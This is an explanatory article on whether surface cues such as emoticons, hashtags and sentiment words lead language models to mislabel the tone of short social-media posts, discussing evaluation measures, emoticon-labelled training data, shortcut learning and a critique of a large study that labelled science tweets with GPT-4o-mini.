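# How emoticons, hashtags and sentiment words mislead language models about the tone of short social-media posts

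## Surface cues, intended tone and what counts as over-reliance

Sentiment analysis means deciding whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Companies use it on product reviews, and social scientists use it on posts about elections, vaccines or new research. Many of them now use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language. A common explanation for these models' mistakes is that they respond to a *surface cue*, a visible feature of the post such as a cheerful word, a smiley or a hashtag, and miss what the writer meant. The problem should be worst for short posts, which provide almost no context compared with a news article. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) offer this explanation for labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini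 gave to tweets about science.

Emoticons and emojis are easy to confuse, but a finding about one need not hold for the other. An *emoticon* is a short run of keyboard characters, such as :) , while an *emoji* is a single pictorial character that may show a face or an object, such as a trophy or a bomb. Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment of Emojis*, contrast the small number of well-known emoticons, whose emotional content is clear, with hundreds of emojis.

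### How a language model labels a post

The user writes a prompt containing an instruction, a fixed list of labels and the post. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), a study of edited texts, uses a typical instruction that gives the categories "positive" and "negative" and ends with "Output the category only!" The model generates a word or two, and a program matches them against the list.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, followed this procedure with GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, on social-media texts in five languages, using the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. They accepted an answer only if it named exactly one of the four labels, and 9 of 50,532 answers failed that check. They also switched off the model's reasoning step, so an observer sees only the post and the label, and explaining why the model chose that label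 requires further tests.

Labelling is *zero-shot* when the prompt contains no labelled examples, and *few-shot* when it contains a few. The older alternative is a *fine-tuned classifier*, usually a much smaller model that researchers have trained further on labelled examples of the task. In every case, researchers score the answers against *reference labels*, which normally come from human annotators.

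The plain score is accuracy, the share of posts on which model and reference label match. It misleads when one class dominates. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts are neutral, 5 positive and 5 negative. A program that answers "neutral" every time is 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report *macro F1*. For each class they compute precision (of the posts that received this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the posts that deserved it, the share that received it), and combine the two:

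F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the simple average of the classes' F1 scores. A program that labels every post neutral scores about 0.95 for neutral and 0 for each of the other two classes, so its macro F1 is about 0.32.

Examples in the prompt often raise the score, but unevenly. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model's macro F1 on SB10k, a collection of German tweets, rose from 0.61 with the basic prompt to 0.65 with one example and 0.69 with several. A Gemini model rose from 0.53 to 0.59 with one example and did not improve with more. Piccolo and colleagues found that the three best zero-shot systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point (0.01 macro F1) below classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset being tested. On single datasets, either approach won by up to 22 points, which is a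 good reason to distrust general claims based on one dataset.

### Wording, tone and stance

Three invented posts show what a label can refer to.

| Post | Sentiment of the wording | Intended tone | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new tram line cut my commute in half. So happy with it!" | positive | positive | for the tram line |
| "Third cancelled tram this week. Love it :) #blessed" | mostly positive | negative | against the tram service |
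| "Thursday 6 pm, room 204: public lecture on the gene-editing breakthrough of 2012." | neutral, with one positive word | neutral | none that a reader can infer |

*Intended tone* is the attitude the writer meant to convey. In the happy commuter's post, it matches the wording. The complaint is sarcastic because its words are cheerful but the writer is annoyed. Labelling the lecture notice positive is an example of *polarity over-assignment*, which means giving neutral text a positive or negative label.

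Only the writer knows the intended tone for certain. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) distinguishes sarcasm that a writer intends from sarcasm that an audience perceives, and presents a dataset of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. Sarcasm detectors of the time scored lower on it than on earlier datasets. Most reference labels come from outside annotators, so they record the tone that readers perceived and serve as a proxy for the intended tone.

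Scott Fahlman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed :-) in 1982 as a way to tell jokes from serious messages, as Kralj Novak and colleagues recount. Readers will understand the tram complaint correctly if they take its smiley as the mark of a joke, but not if they take it as a sign of happiness. The same cue supports opposite labels, depending on the words around it.

*Stance* means being for or against a particular target, and it is distinct from sentiment. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" shows support without any sentiment words. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes a tweet with positive sentiment that opposes legal abortion, and another that is clearly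 negative about Hillary Clinton but supports her.

Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well a tweet's sentiment predicts its stance, meaning whether it is for or against a target. Annotators labelled more than 4,000 tweets for both. A hypothetical system, given the correct sentiment of every tweet and the best rule for turning sentiment into stance on each topic, scored 53.1 out of 100 on the "for" and "against" classes, averaged over five topics. A simple classifier that used only sequences of words and characters scored 58.0. It was also not uncommon for a tweet to oppose a target that its hashtag seemed to favour. A researcher who wants to measure stance but asks a model for sentiment will therefore count some correct sentiment labels as errors.

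### When a cue is good evidence

A model should not ignore emojis, because they carry information about a post's tone. Kralj Novak and colleagues had 83 people label the sentiment of 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. Of the tweets with emojis, 53.9% were positive, compared with 36.6% of those without. Where two annotators had labelled the same tweet, they agreed on 64.1% of those with emojis and 58.3% of those without. Kralj Novak and colleagues do not conclude that emojis caused these differences, and people may simply add emojis to posts that are already happier and clearer in tone. This hardly matters for a classifier, which can use the correlation whatever its cause.

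Correlation alone cannot distinguish proper from improper use of a cue. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in reviews by people who like pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The counts in the data do not reveal this difference, and Eisenstein argues that defining a spurious cue requires knowledge of the language and the task.

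*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the difference precise with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label of a text that has both the feature and that label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a text that has neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and an ideal model would ignore it. The word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Every competent reader relies on it together with the words it combines with, and a model goes wrong only when it ignores those other words.

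Sentiment words and smileys mostly seem to be the same kind of cue as "not", but both probabilities vary with the context. In the lecture notice, replacing "breakthrough" with "discovery" would leave the tone just as neutral, so the word is about as relevant there as the director's name. *Over-reliance*, then, means giving a cue more weight than it deserves as evidence of the intended tone. Because a cue may deserve no weight in one post and a good deal in another, over-reliance needs two measures.

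### The flip rate

A *controlled edit* changes one cue in a post and leaves the rest alone. Human readers see both versions, and the pair is kept only if they agree that the tone has stayed the same. The model then labels each version separately.

flip rate = pairs on which the label changes ÷ all pairs kept

If the label changes on 30 of 200 pairs, the flip rate is 15%. The lecture notice would make a good pair, with "breakthrough" in one version and "discovery" in the other. The tram complaint might not, since some readers could find it angrier without its smiley. The readers' check brings the knowledge that Eisenstein asks for into the measurement.

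Some flips have nothing to do with the cue. GPT-6 Luna, as Piccolo and colleagues used it, can return different answers to the same request. A careful experimenter will also submit unedited posts twice and subtract the flips between the two runs from the total, or at least report them.

The measure descends from the invariance test of Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, which counts how often a harmless edit changes a prediction. In November 2019 they added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines. The sentiment prediction changed in 9.6% of cases for Microsoft's commercial system, 13.4% for Google's and 24.8% for Amazon's. Those products say little about present models, but the method has aged well, partly because it needs no reference labels. (The name can cause trouble. In *Truth or Twist?* the "label flip rate" concerns edits that are supposed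 to change the label, so a high value there is a success.)

The flip rate can't show whether a model relies too heavily on a cue that the tone depends on. If an edit turns praise into a complaint, the label should change. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a test with such edits a sensitivity test, and a model can pass it while relying on the cue alone. Joshi and colleagues conclude that for necessary features, such as these cues, one has to keep the cue and vary the rest of the text, so that the same cue occurs with different correct labels.

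### The conflict gap

Sort a set of posts by whether the cue and the intended tone agree. Sincere praise with a smiley goes into one group, the tram complaint into the other. The *conflict gap* is the accuracy on posts where they agree minus the accuracy on posts where they conflict. Then compute the same gap for human readers who did not supply the reference labels. With invented numbers:

| | Cue and tone agree | Cue and tone conflict | Gap |
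|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Human readers | 97% | 88% | 9 points |

Only the excess, 25 − 9 = 16 points, is a candidate for over-reliance, because people also find sarcasm hard and are swayed by cues. In *Truth or Twist?*, people read edited sentence pairs and judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Their answers suggested that the inserted keywords strongly influenced them.

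Even the excess can mislead, because conflicting posts may also be hard for the model, but not for people, for reasons unrelated to the cue. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned classifier of the 2019 generation, on the same kind of sentence-pair task. The cue was word overlap between the two sentences, which suggests that one follows from the other. On one test set, accuracy fell from 99.9% where the cue was right to 56.2% where it was wrong, a gap of 43.7 points. On another, it fell from 97.1% to 93.6%, a gap of 3.5 points. The model and the cue were the same in both tests, but the first set contained constructions, such as passives, that were rare in the second, which came from the same collection as the training data. People find most such sentences easy, so a comparison with human readers would not have removed the problem.

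Checking which wrong label the model chose can help identify over-reliance. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models that face a misleading cue about what a piece of code does, divides wrong answers into those that match the cue and those that match neither the cue nor the truth. In the invented example, the model fails on 30 of every 100 conflicting posts. If 27 of those 30 errors match the label the cue suggests, over-reliance is a good explanation; if only half do, there is probably another cause. The check requires at least three labels, because with only "positive" and "negative", every error on a conflicting post matches the cue. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports errors that match the cue, with language models tending to answer "support" wrongly for positively worded texts and "against" wrongly for negatively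 worded ones.

### Other explanations of an error

At least three things other than a conspicuous cue can cause a model to mislabel a post that contains one, so the wrong label alone doesn't prove that the cue caused it.

The category may be undefined. Mohammad and colleagues observe that researchers often ask annotators to label text "positive", "negative" or "neutral" without defining the terms. In one of their example tweets, the speaker asks God to keep the casualties at a navy yard minimal. Either "positive" or "negative" is defensible, because the wording is kind but the event is terrible. They solved this by asking what kind of *language* the speaker was using. A model whose prompt doesn't define "positive" has the same latitude as those annotators, and may count the lecture notice as positive because it concerns good news. If adding a definition to the prompt corrects the label, the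 error was at least partly due to the prompt.

A post may also lack the context needed to judge its tone. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that "Yeah, right." can be sincere agreement or a dismissal. If the tram complaint had read only "Love it :) #blessed", nobody could have identified it as a complaint without knowing about the trams. The cues would be the only evidence, and "positive" would be the sensible guess. Human readers who see only the post should also misjudge its tone, and the preceding messages should help both them and the model.

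Finally, people may dispute the reference label. Two annotators agreed on 58.3% of the tweets without emojis. Mohammad and colleagues set aside 28% of their items because fewer than 60% of the annotators agreed on the stance. A dataset that keeps such posts and assigns them the majority label will count a model as wrong whenever it gives the answer that a large minority chose. That can distort the conflict gap, particularly if annotators disagree more about sarcastic posts than sincere ones. The flip rate is less affected because it compares the model's answers with each other.

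## Why a model might give these cues too much weight

The usual argument starts with the data used to train sentiment classifiers. In the 2000s, a classifier needed thousands of labelled posts, and paying people to label them was slow and expensive. Many researchers instead used the emoticons in the posts as labels.

### Emoticons as labels

*The emojification of sentiment on social media* (Yin, Alkhalifa and Zubiaga, 2021) describes *distant supervision*, in which a researcher lists symbols with a clear sentiment, collects posts that contain them and labels each post by its symbol. For example, the researcher labels "I've enjoyed watching the show today :)" as positive, then removes the smiley before training.

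In 2005, Read tried using emoticons as sentiment labels for 766,000 posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. According to *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), Read's classifiers learned from 22,000 of the posts and predicted the labels of the rest with up to 70% accuracy, but barely beat chance on film reviews and newswire articles. Go, Bhayani and Huang applied the method to Twitter in 2009. According to *A Heterogeneous Graphical Model to Understand User-Level Sentiments in Social Media* (2019), they gathered 800,000 tweets with positive emoticons and 800,000 with negative ones between April and June, and labelled another 359 by hand for testing. Their collection is now known as Sentiment140.

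This method labels each post by its cue. The tram complaint would enter the training set as a happy post because of its smiley, and its other words, including "cancelled", would each count as slight evidence of happiness. A classifier that labelled the complaint unhappy would be marked wrong. The training set would also contain no neutral posts, so a model trained only on it could not label the lecture notice neutral.

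Yin and colleagues checked their symbols against tweets that people had already labelled:

| Symbol in the tweet | People said positive | People said neutral | People said negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 510 | 95 | 19 |
| Negative | 9 | 27 | 71 |

The symbol matched the human label on 82% of tweets with a positive symbol and 66% of those with a negative one. Most of the mismatches were tweets that people had labelled neutral, which Yin and colleagues attribute mainly to sentiment too mild for the annotators to count. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Yin and colleagues had used the same human-labelled datasets to remove ambiguous emoticons from their list.

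Most classifiers trained by distant supervision, which uses the emoticons in posts as sentiment labels, can't rely too heavily on them because they never see any during training. Go and colleagues deleted the emoticons from the training text, according to necromuralist's *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision*, a set of reading notes on the project. *PELESent* (2017) labelled about 980,000 Portuguese tweets by emoji and emoticon, and also deleted the symbols so that models would not learn them as indicators. Such a classifier learns which words tend to accompany a smiley, so distant supervision better explains too much trust in "love" or "#blessed" than too much trust in the smiley itself.

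*BB_twtr at SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2017) used emoticons to label 10 million tweets, but its preprocessing replaced several emoticons with placeholder words for "smile" or "sad face" instead of deleting them. If those placeholders stayed in the 10 million tweets, as the description implies, the classifier could get a tweet's label directly from the placeholder. Hogenboom, Bal and colleagues hand-coded the link between emoticons and sentiment. Their classifier looks up an emoticon's sentiment and assigns it to the text that the emoticon affects.

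Cues can also determine the labels of posts that do not contain them. Kiritchenko, Zhu and Mohammad (2014), in *Sentiment Analysis of Short Informal Texts*, automatically generated lists of sentiment words from tweets with emoticons or sentiment hashtags. *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) uses word lists to label tweets in English, Sepedi and Setswana. It first uses emojis to label the tweets that contain them, then lists the words that occur in only one of the three classes, and gives each remaining tweet the class whose list covers most of its words. If people often add a happy emoji to announcements of public lectures, "lecture" could end up on the positive list.

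### What a model can learn from emojis

A model trained on labels taken from cues can still learn to read beyond the surface, and DeepMoji is the best evidence of this. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) trained it on 1,246 million tweets, each with at least one of 64 common emojis, to predict which emoji had been in the text. Its top prediction was right 17.0% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing.

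Felbo and colleagues then trained DeepMoji further on eight small human-labelled datasets for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. It beat the best earlier method on all of them. On two sarcasm datasets from debate forums, its F1 scores were 0.69 and 0.75, compared with 0.63 and 0.72 for the earlier method. This suggests that DeepMoji had learned more than "smiley means happy", because a model that had learned only that should have become worse at sarcasm.

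The number of labels and the classifier's design both help to explain DeepMoji's result. When Felbo and colleagues reduced the 64 emojis to two labels, positive and negative, performance fell on every dataset. Two labels blur many differences that 64 can capture, such as the one between a sincere "love" and a bitter one. The same cue-based labels can also produce very different models. A simpler classifier trained on the same emoji-labelled tweets, but unable to combine each word with its context, reached 63% on YouTube comments, where DeepMoji reached 93%.

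### The link to current models

General language models are less directly connected to this history. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) presents FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 62 existing datasets, including Sentiment140, that were rewritten as instructions. Sentiment140 probably had little influence on the final model, because the developers used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, and examples beyond the first 3,000 did not increase a dataset's share of the training mixture.

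A later version of that collection, FlanV2, also contains Sentiment140. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) confirm that OLMo-2-7B, a language model with public training data, was trained on it. They could not establish whether OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 4 was. At least one recent model has therefore learned from the emoticon-labelled tweets of 2009, but nobody has measured how much those tweets changed the way it labels sentiment.

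A general model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of ordinary text, which usually still contains the smileys its writers used. Smileys mostly accompany happy text, so the model will learn that association. But it also has to predict what follows "Third cancelled tram this week. Love it", and when a smiley comes next, the model can learn that smileys sometimes accompany complaints. We can't tell from the training data alone which association will affect the model more.

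### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a *shortcut* when it uses an easy feature that usually predicts the label instead of a harder one that would predict it more reliably. In the counts from Yin and colleagues, the rule "go by the symbol" matches the human label on 581 of the 609 tweets that aren't neutral, or 95%. A model that saw the symbols and trained on those labels could adopt this rule and make errors on only 28 tweets. It would then have only those 28 from which to learn everything else about what the writers meant.

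Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, examined an extreme case of this, using small language models and a puzzle unrelated to sentiment. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form a star, with several arms leading out from a centre. It must write out, point by point, the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first step requires a choice. During training the model sees the correct previous point at every later step, so it quickly learns to find the next one by looking up a single link. It then has only one point per example from which to learn how to choose the arm, and it ends up choosing no better than chance.

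Several small changes made the puzzle learnable. One was hiding some of the previous points during training, though the models still struggled with larger stars. Frydenlund rejects earlier researchers' view that the puzzle was a sign of a basic flaw in next-word prediction. Whether a shortcut prevents a model from learning the harder rule depends on details of its training, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial model.

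The evidence from full-sized language models concerns a different cue, the grammatical pattern of the instruction. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 93% of the facts correctly when synonyms replaced words in the pattern, and also 93% when antonyms destroyed the meaning, so it evidently relied more on the pattern than on the meaning. Accuracy with synonyms fell to 42% when the researchers used the pattern of a different type of fact.

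They also varied the instructions for labelling Sentiment140 tweets. For instructions reworded with synonyms, they compared two groups of tweet-instruction pairs:

| Model | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These large drops are hard to interpret. A pair counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original instruction, and unfamiliar otherwise. A slightly reworded instruction will often fail where the original failed, whether or not the model uses a shortcut. The experiment also did not change any cues inside the tweets. It left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so it is a poor guide to what current models do when they reason. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger, and shows that a large language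 model *can* let a superficial pattern override meaning.

### Why short posts should suffer more

Arithmetic with odds shows why a model that gives a cue too much weight is likely to misread tweets more often than articles.

Take 1,000 tweets about science, of which 200 are positive and 800 are not. The odds of positive to not positive are 200:800, or 1:4. A low starting figure is reasonable, since Yang and colleagues found that tweets about research were mostly neutral, although a language model supplied those labels too. Now suppose that the word "breakthrough" occurs in 6% of the positive tweets and 2% of the others. That makes 12 positive tweets and 16 others, so a tweet with the word is positive with probability 12/28, or 43%. The word is three times as common in positive tweets, and it multiplies the odds by three:

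new odds = old odds × factor = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

"Not positive" is still the better label. A model that uses a factor of 12 instead gets odds of 1/4 × 12 = 3, or a probability of 75%, and wrongly labels the tweet positive.

The same word could also appear in a news article that goes on to describe a small trial, doubtful colleagues and years of further work. Such text is ten times as common in articles that are not positive as in articles that are, so it multiplies the odds of a positive tone by 1/10. The starting odds stay at 1:4 for simplicity, although Yang and colleagues found a wider range of sentiment in news articles.

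| | Word given its proper factor of 3 | Word given a factor of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 43% positive | 75% positive |
| Article | 7% positive | 23% positive |

The model misjudges the word just as badly in the article, but the label is still right because 23% is below one half. More generally, if a model inflates the odds of "positive" by a factor of *k*, its label is wrong only when the correct odds lie between 1/*k* and 1. Here *k* is 4, so that range is 0.25 to 1. The tweet's correct odds, 0.75, fall within it, while the article's, 0.075, do not. Overweighting therefore causes wrong labels in close cases, and posts with little context are more likely to be close.

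The model can still misjudge an article, though. If the context contributed a factor of only 1/2, the correct probability would be 27% and the model's would be 60%, so it would get the tone wrong. Several cues of the same kind can produce a larger error. Suppose an article contains three different positive words, the model gives each a factor of 12 instead of the correct 3, and the context contributes the original factor of 1/10. The correct probability is then 40%, but the model's is 98%. (Multiplying the factors assumes that, among texts of the same tone, each piece of evidence occurs independently of the others, which is rarely exactly true.) Additional text helps when it brings other kinds of evidence, but can hurt when it adds more cues of the same kind.

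Tweets are difficult for reasons besides their length. When trained without the sentiment datasets, FLAN scored 97.8% on Yelp reviews and 94.1% on long film reviews, but only 69.9% on the tweets in Sentiment140. It scored 92.6% on SST-2, which consists of short extracts from film reviews. Those extracts are often no longer than a tweet, so much of the gap must come from something else, such as slang, missing context or doubtful labels.

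A different fault can produce the same wrong answers. A model might give "breakthrough" its proper factor of 3 but start from a 50% chance that any tweet is positive, which is the share in Go and colleagues' collection. Its odds for the tweet are then 1 × 3 = 3, or 75%, and its probability for the article is again 23%. These answers alone don't show whether the model overweights the word or overestimates the share of positive tweets. A tweet with no cue would distinguish the two faults, because the first model would give it a 20% probability of being positive and the second would give it 50%. Removing only the word from a tweet would also distinguish them.

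The factor of 12 is invented. We can't determine the real factor for any deployed model from the history of the training data or the theory of shortcuts, or even establish that it is too large. A model could also give a cue too little weight.

### What writers use these cues for

Even the proper factor for a smiley is hard to state, because people use smileys for several purposes. In "Home at last :)" the smiley expresses a feeling. In the tram complaint the writer uses it to warn readers not to take the cheerful words literally, much as Fahlman intended. It can also soften bad news, as in "Missed the last tram, walking home :)", where the writer is neither delighted nor sarcastic. Felbo and colleagues similarly observe that a positive emoji may settle the meaning of an ambiguous sentence or accompany text that is otherwise rather negative. They cite Kunneman, Liebrecht and van den Bosch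 (2014) on the same double use of hashtags such as #nice and #lame.

Mohammad and colleagues point out that someone who mocks a person may enjoy doing so while holding a negative attitude towards that person. A laughing emoji in such a post accurately reflects the writer's mood, but the right label for the post again depends on how the researcher defined "positive".

Hashtags, unlike emoticons, can name a post's topic. In the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, #hillary2016 mostly indicated the topic, while #HillNo showed the writer's stance. They removed the hashtags they had used to find the tweets, so that classifiers could not rely on such obvious cues, and then had people label the remaining text. They did not simply reuse the original hashtags as labels, partly because a tweet may no longer express the same stance without its hashtag. A model that learned to ignore hashtags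 would miss the writer's opinion in tweets where the hashtag is needed to express it.

Yin and colleagues also observe that people put positive emoticons in negative tweets more often than they put negative emoticons in positive ones. With neutral tweets again left out, 19 of the 90 negative tweets (21%) had a positive symbol, while only 9 of the 519 positive tweets (1.7%) had a negative one. Among tweets with a symbol of either kind, a positive symbol multiplies the odds of positive to negative by roughly 4.7, and a negative symbol multiplies the odds of negative to positive by roughly 45. The second estimate rests on just nine tweets and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, a negative symbol seems to be much stronger evidence than a positive one, and a model that treated them as equal and opposite would misjudge at least one of them. Sarcasm tests select posts whose wording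 and tone disagree, so they concentrate on the cases where a positive symbol is least reliable.

How strongly a cue indicates tone can change over time, so a weight that was right for the tweets in an old training set may be too high or too low for posts written now. In a collection of 184 million tweets in seven languages, Yin and colleagues found that emojis were far more common than emoticons by 2020. The plain smiley dropped out of the five most frequent positive symbols in 2019, but the plain frown was still second among the negative ones in 2020. People who still type :) may differ from those who typed it in 2009, and Felbo and colleagues note that the intended meaning of an emoji can drift as well.

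## Labelling 18.6 million tweets and 2 million news articles

Yang and colleagues offered the surface-cue explanation for one puzzling result. Their study mainly asked which of 20.9 million scientific papers from 2012 to 2019 reached the public through news outlets and which through Twitter. They treated the tone of the coverage as a side question in the supplement.

To answer it, they gathered 18.6 million tweets that mention the papers, leaving out plain retweets, which mostly repeat other tweets. They also had the text of 2.06 million news articles, about 65% of those they had tried to download. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled both collections twice, using one prompt that defined "positive", "negative" and "neutral" and another that did not. A second model then labelled each collection as a check. For tweets, this was a RoBERTa-based classifier trained on 124 million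 tweets and then fine-tuned on labelled sentiment data. For news, it was Llama 3 8B, a small general model from Meta.

Each text received three scores that add up to one. It counted as neutral, positive or negative if its score for that category reached 0.5.

| | Neutral | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, GPT-4o-mini with definitions | 72.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Tweets, GPT-4o-mini without definitions | 47.9% | 36.9% | 14.2% |
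| Tweets, RoBERTa classifier | 78.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| News, GPT-4o-mini with definitions | 14.4% | 53.2% | 20.3% |
| News, GPT-4o-mini without definitions | 2.6% | 61.3% | 22.3% |
| News, Llama 3 8B | 1.2% | 72.0% | 19.6% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because of the counting rule. A tweet that scores 0.5 for neutral and 0.5 for positive counts in both categories, and the top row's total of 102.2% means that at least 2.2% of tweets were counted twice. A news article with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 counts in no category, as was the case for at least 12% of the articles that GPT-4o-mini labelled with definitions. A tiny change in scores can therefore change the category of a text near the threshold, and the totals don't show how far the scores moved.

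Without the definitions, the neutral share of tweets fell by 24.4 points, or about 4.5 million tweets, while the positive share more than doubled. Yang and colleagues looked at tweets whose label in this run differed from both of the other labellings. They describe the examples they print as neutral posts that pass on a finding or promote a paper, much like the lecture notice. They suggest that models labelling tweets "may over-rely on surface features" such as positive or negative words, emoticons and hashtags, because tweets lack the longer context of news articles.

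They present this only as a possibility, and their main conclusions do not depend on it. Neutral is the largest category for tweets in all three labellings, and positive is the largest for news. They slightly overstate the result by calling the finding of a neutral majority robust, since 47.9% is not a majority.

### Cues or definitions?

GPT-4o-mini labelled the same tweets both times, and only the prompt changed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the definitions, not how often a smiley, hashtag or sentiment word changes the label. Applying the result to these surface cues requires assuming that the definitions worked by making the model rely less on the cues.

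A simpler explanation is that "neutral" was not defined for the model, which may have counted good news as positive. It would then label an invented tweet such as "New trial: daily walking halves the risk of a second stroke" as positive even if it had not given too much weight to any cue in it.

The results for news fit this simpler explanation better. Removing the definitions cost tweets about a third of their neutral share, but it cost news articles about four fifths of theirs. The fall was larger for tweets in percentage points, 24.4 against 11.8, though news had only 14.4 points to lose. In terms of odds, the comparison goes the other way:

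| | Odds of neutral, with definitions | Odds of neutral, without | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.6 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 0.17 | 0.027 | 6.3 |

If tweets changed category because they lack context, articles should have changed less. No single measure can show whether they did, because the size of the change also depends on how many texts were already close to the boundary between categories. But the effect clearly occurs in articles too.

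Yang and colleagues explain the news result differently, citing earlier findings that language models predict the most common class too often. That class is "positive" for science news but "neutral" for tweets, so the same tendency would have raised the share of tweets labelled neutral when the definitions were removed. Instead, that share fell. Their explanation for news therefore fails for tweets, and their explanation for tweets, a lack of context, doesn't apply to news articles. An undefined boundary between neutral and positive accounts for both results.

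The surface-cue explanation could be stretched to cover news, since an article can contain a dozen cheerful words and several cues of the same kind can add up to a large error. But then the additional text would not be protecting the model, and the contrast between tweets and articles would disappear.

Both explanations can be true. Without definitions, the model may treat a word such as "breakthrough" as enough for a positive label, and a definition may correct this. A researcher could test this by submitting the lecture notice with "breakthrough" and again with "discovery", using each of the two prompts. If the word causes the error, the model should label the "discovery" version neutral even without definitions. If the undefined category causes it, the model should label both versions positive without definitions and neutral with them. Over many such pairs, if swapping the word often changed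 the label without definitions but rarely with them, that would show that the definitions work by reducing reliance on the word.

The existing 18.6 million pairs of labels could provide a rougher test without any new labelling. Many of the tweets must contain no sentiment word, emoticon or hashtag. If the neutral share fell just as far among those tweets, these cues could not be the main cause.

The closest the supplement comes to such an analysis is its study of *frames*, the angles from which a text presents its subject. GPT-4o-mini identified frames in a random 5% of the texts, grouped by the labels it had assigned using definitions. It found a frame of breakthrough, hype or novelty, with keywords such as "breakthrough", "amazing" and "exciting", in 47.6% of the tweets it had labelled positive and 8.6% of those it had labelled neutral. This difference would be expected whether the words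 are good evidence of a positive tone or the model overrates them.

Many tweets with this frame were still labelled neutral, though, because neutral tweets are so much more common. Of every 1,000 tweets, GPT-4o-mini with definitions labelled about 79 with the frame positive and 62 neutral, so more than four in ten of the tweets with this frame were neutral, leaving negative tweets aside. If the surface-cue explanation is right, those 62 should be among the first to be relabelled positive when the definitions are removed. Yang and colleagues ran the frame analysis only on the labels made with definitions, so we cannot tell from their figures whether this happened.

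### What the labels were checked against

Yang and colleagues did not use a human-labelled sample of these tweets as the standard. They treat the labels made without definitions as mistaken largely because the other two sets of labels differ from them, and they describe the agreement between those two sets as strong. The totals are similar, with 72.3% of tweets neutral in one set and 78.3% in the other. But two labellers who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 60% of tweets, because both would label most tweets neutral. With these totals, the two sets could share a neutral label on as few as 51% of tweets. Establishing agreement requires counting the tweets that received the same label in both sets.

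The classifier is also an imperfect standard. Yang and colleagues quote an accuracy of 72.8% for it on other datasets. It learned what counts as neutral from people's labels, so it follows the labellers' convention. A definition in the prompt may have moved GPT-4o-mini closer to that convention without making it better at understanding tweets.

One of the earlier studies they cite in support is *Adapting sentiment analysis for tweets linking to scientific papers* (2015), for which Friedrich, Bowman and colleagues read 1,000 random tweets and judged 94.8% of them neutral, 4.3% positive and 0.9% negative. They then adjusted these labels slightly to allow for things that software of the time could not detect, such as irony, and compared the output of two programs with the adjusted labels. One, SentiStrength, looks up words in a list of sentiment scores. The other, Sentiment140, shares its name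 with the 2009 collection of emoticon-labelled tweets.

| | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (adjusted labels) | 95.3% | 4.1% | 0.6% | |
| Sentiment140 | 97.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 94.3% |
| SentiStrength | 54.0% | 12.2% | 33.8% | 56.8% |
| SentiStrength, paper titles removed | 80.6% | 8.2% | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| SentiStrength, titles removed and word list shortened | 89.2% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 92.9% |

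Sentiment140's totals look excellent, and so does its agreement with people. Yet it found only 6 of the 41 positive tweets and none of the 6 negative ones. A program that answered "neutral" every time would have agreed with people on 95.3% of the tweets, one point more than Sentiment140 did. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

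kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

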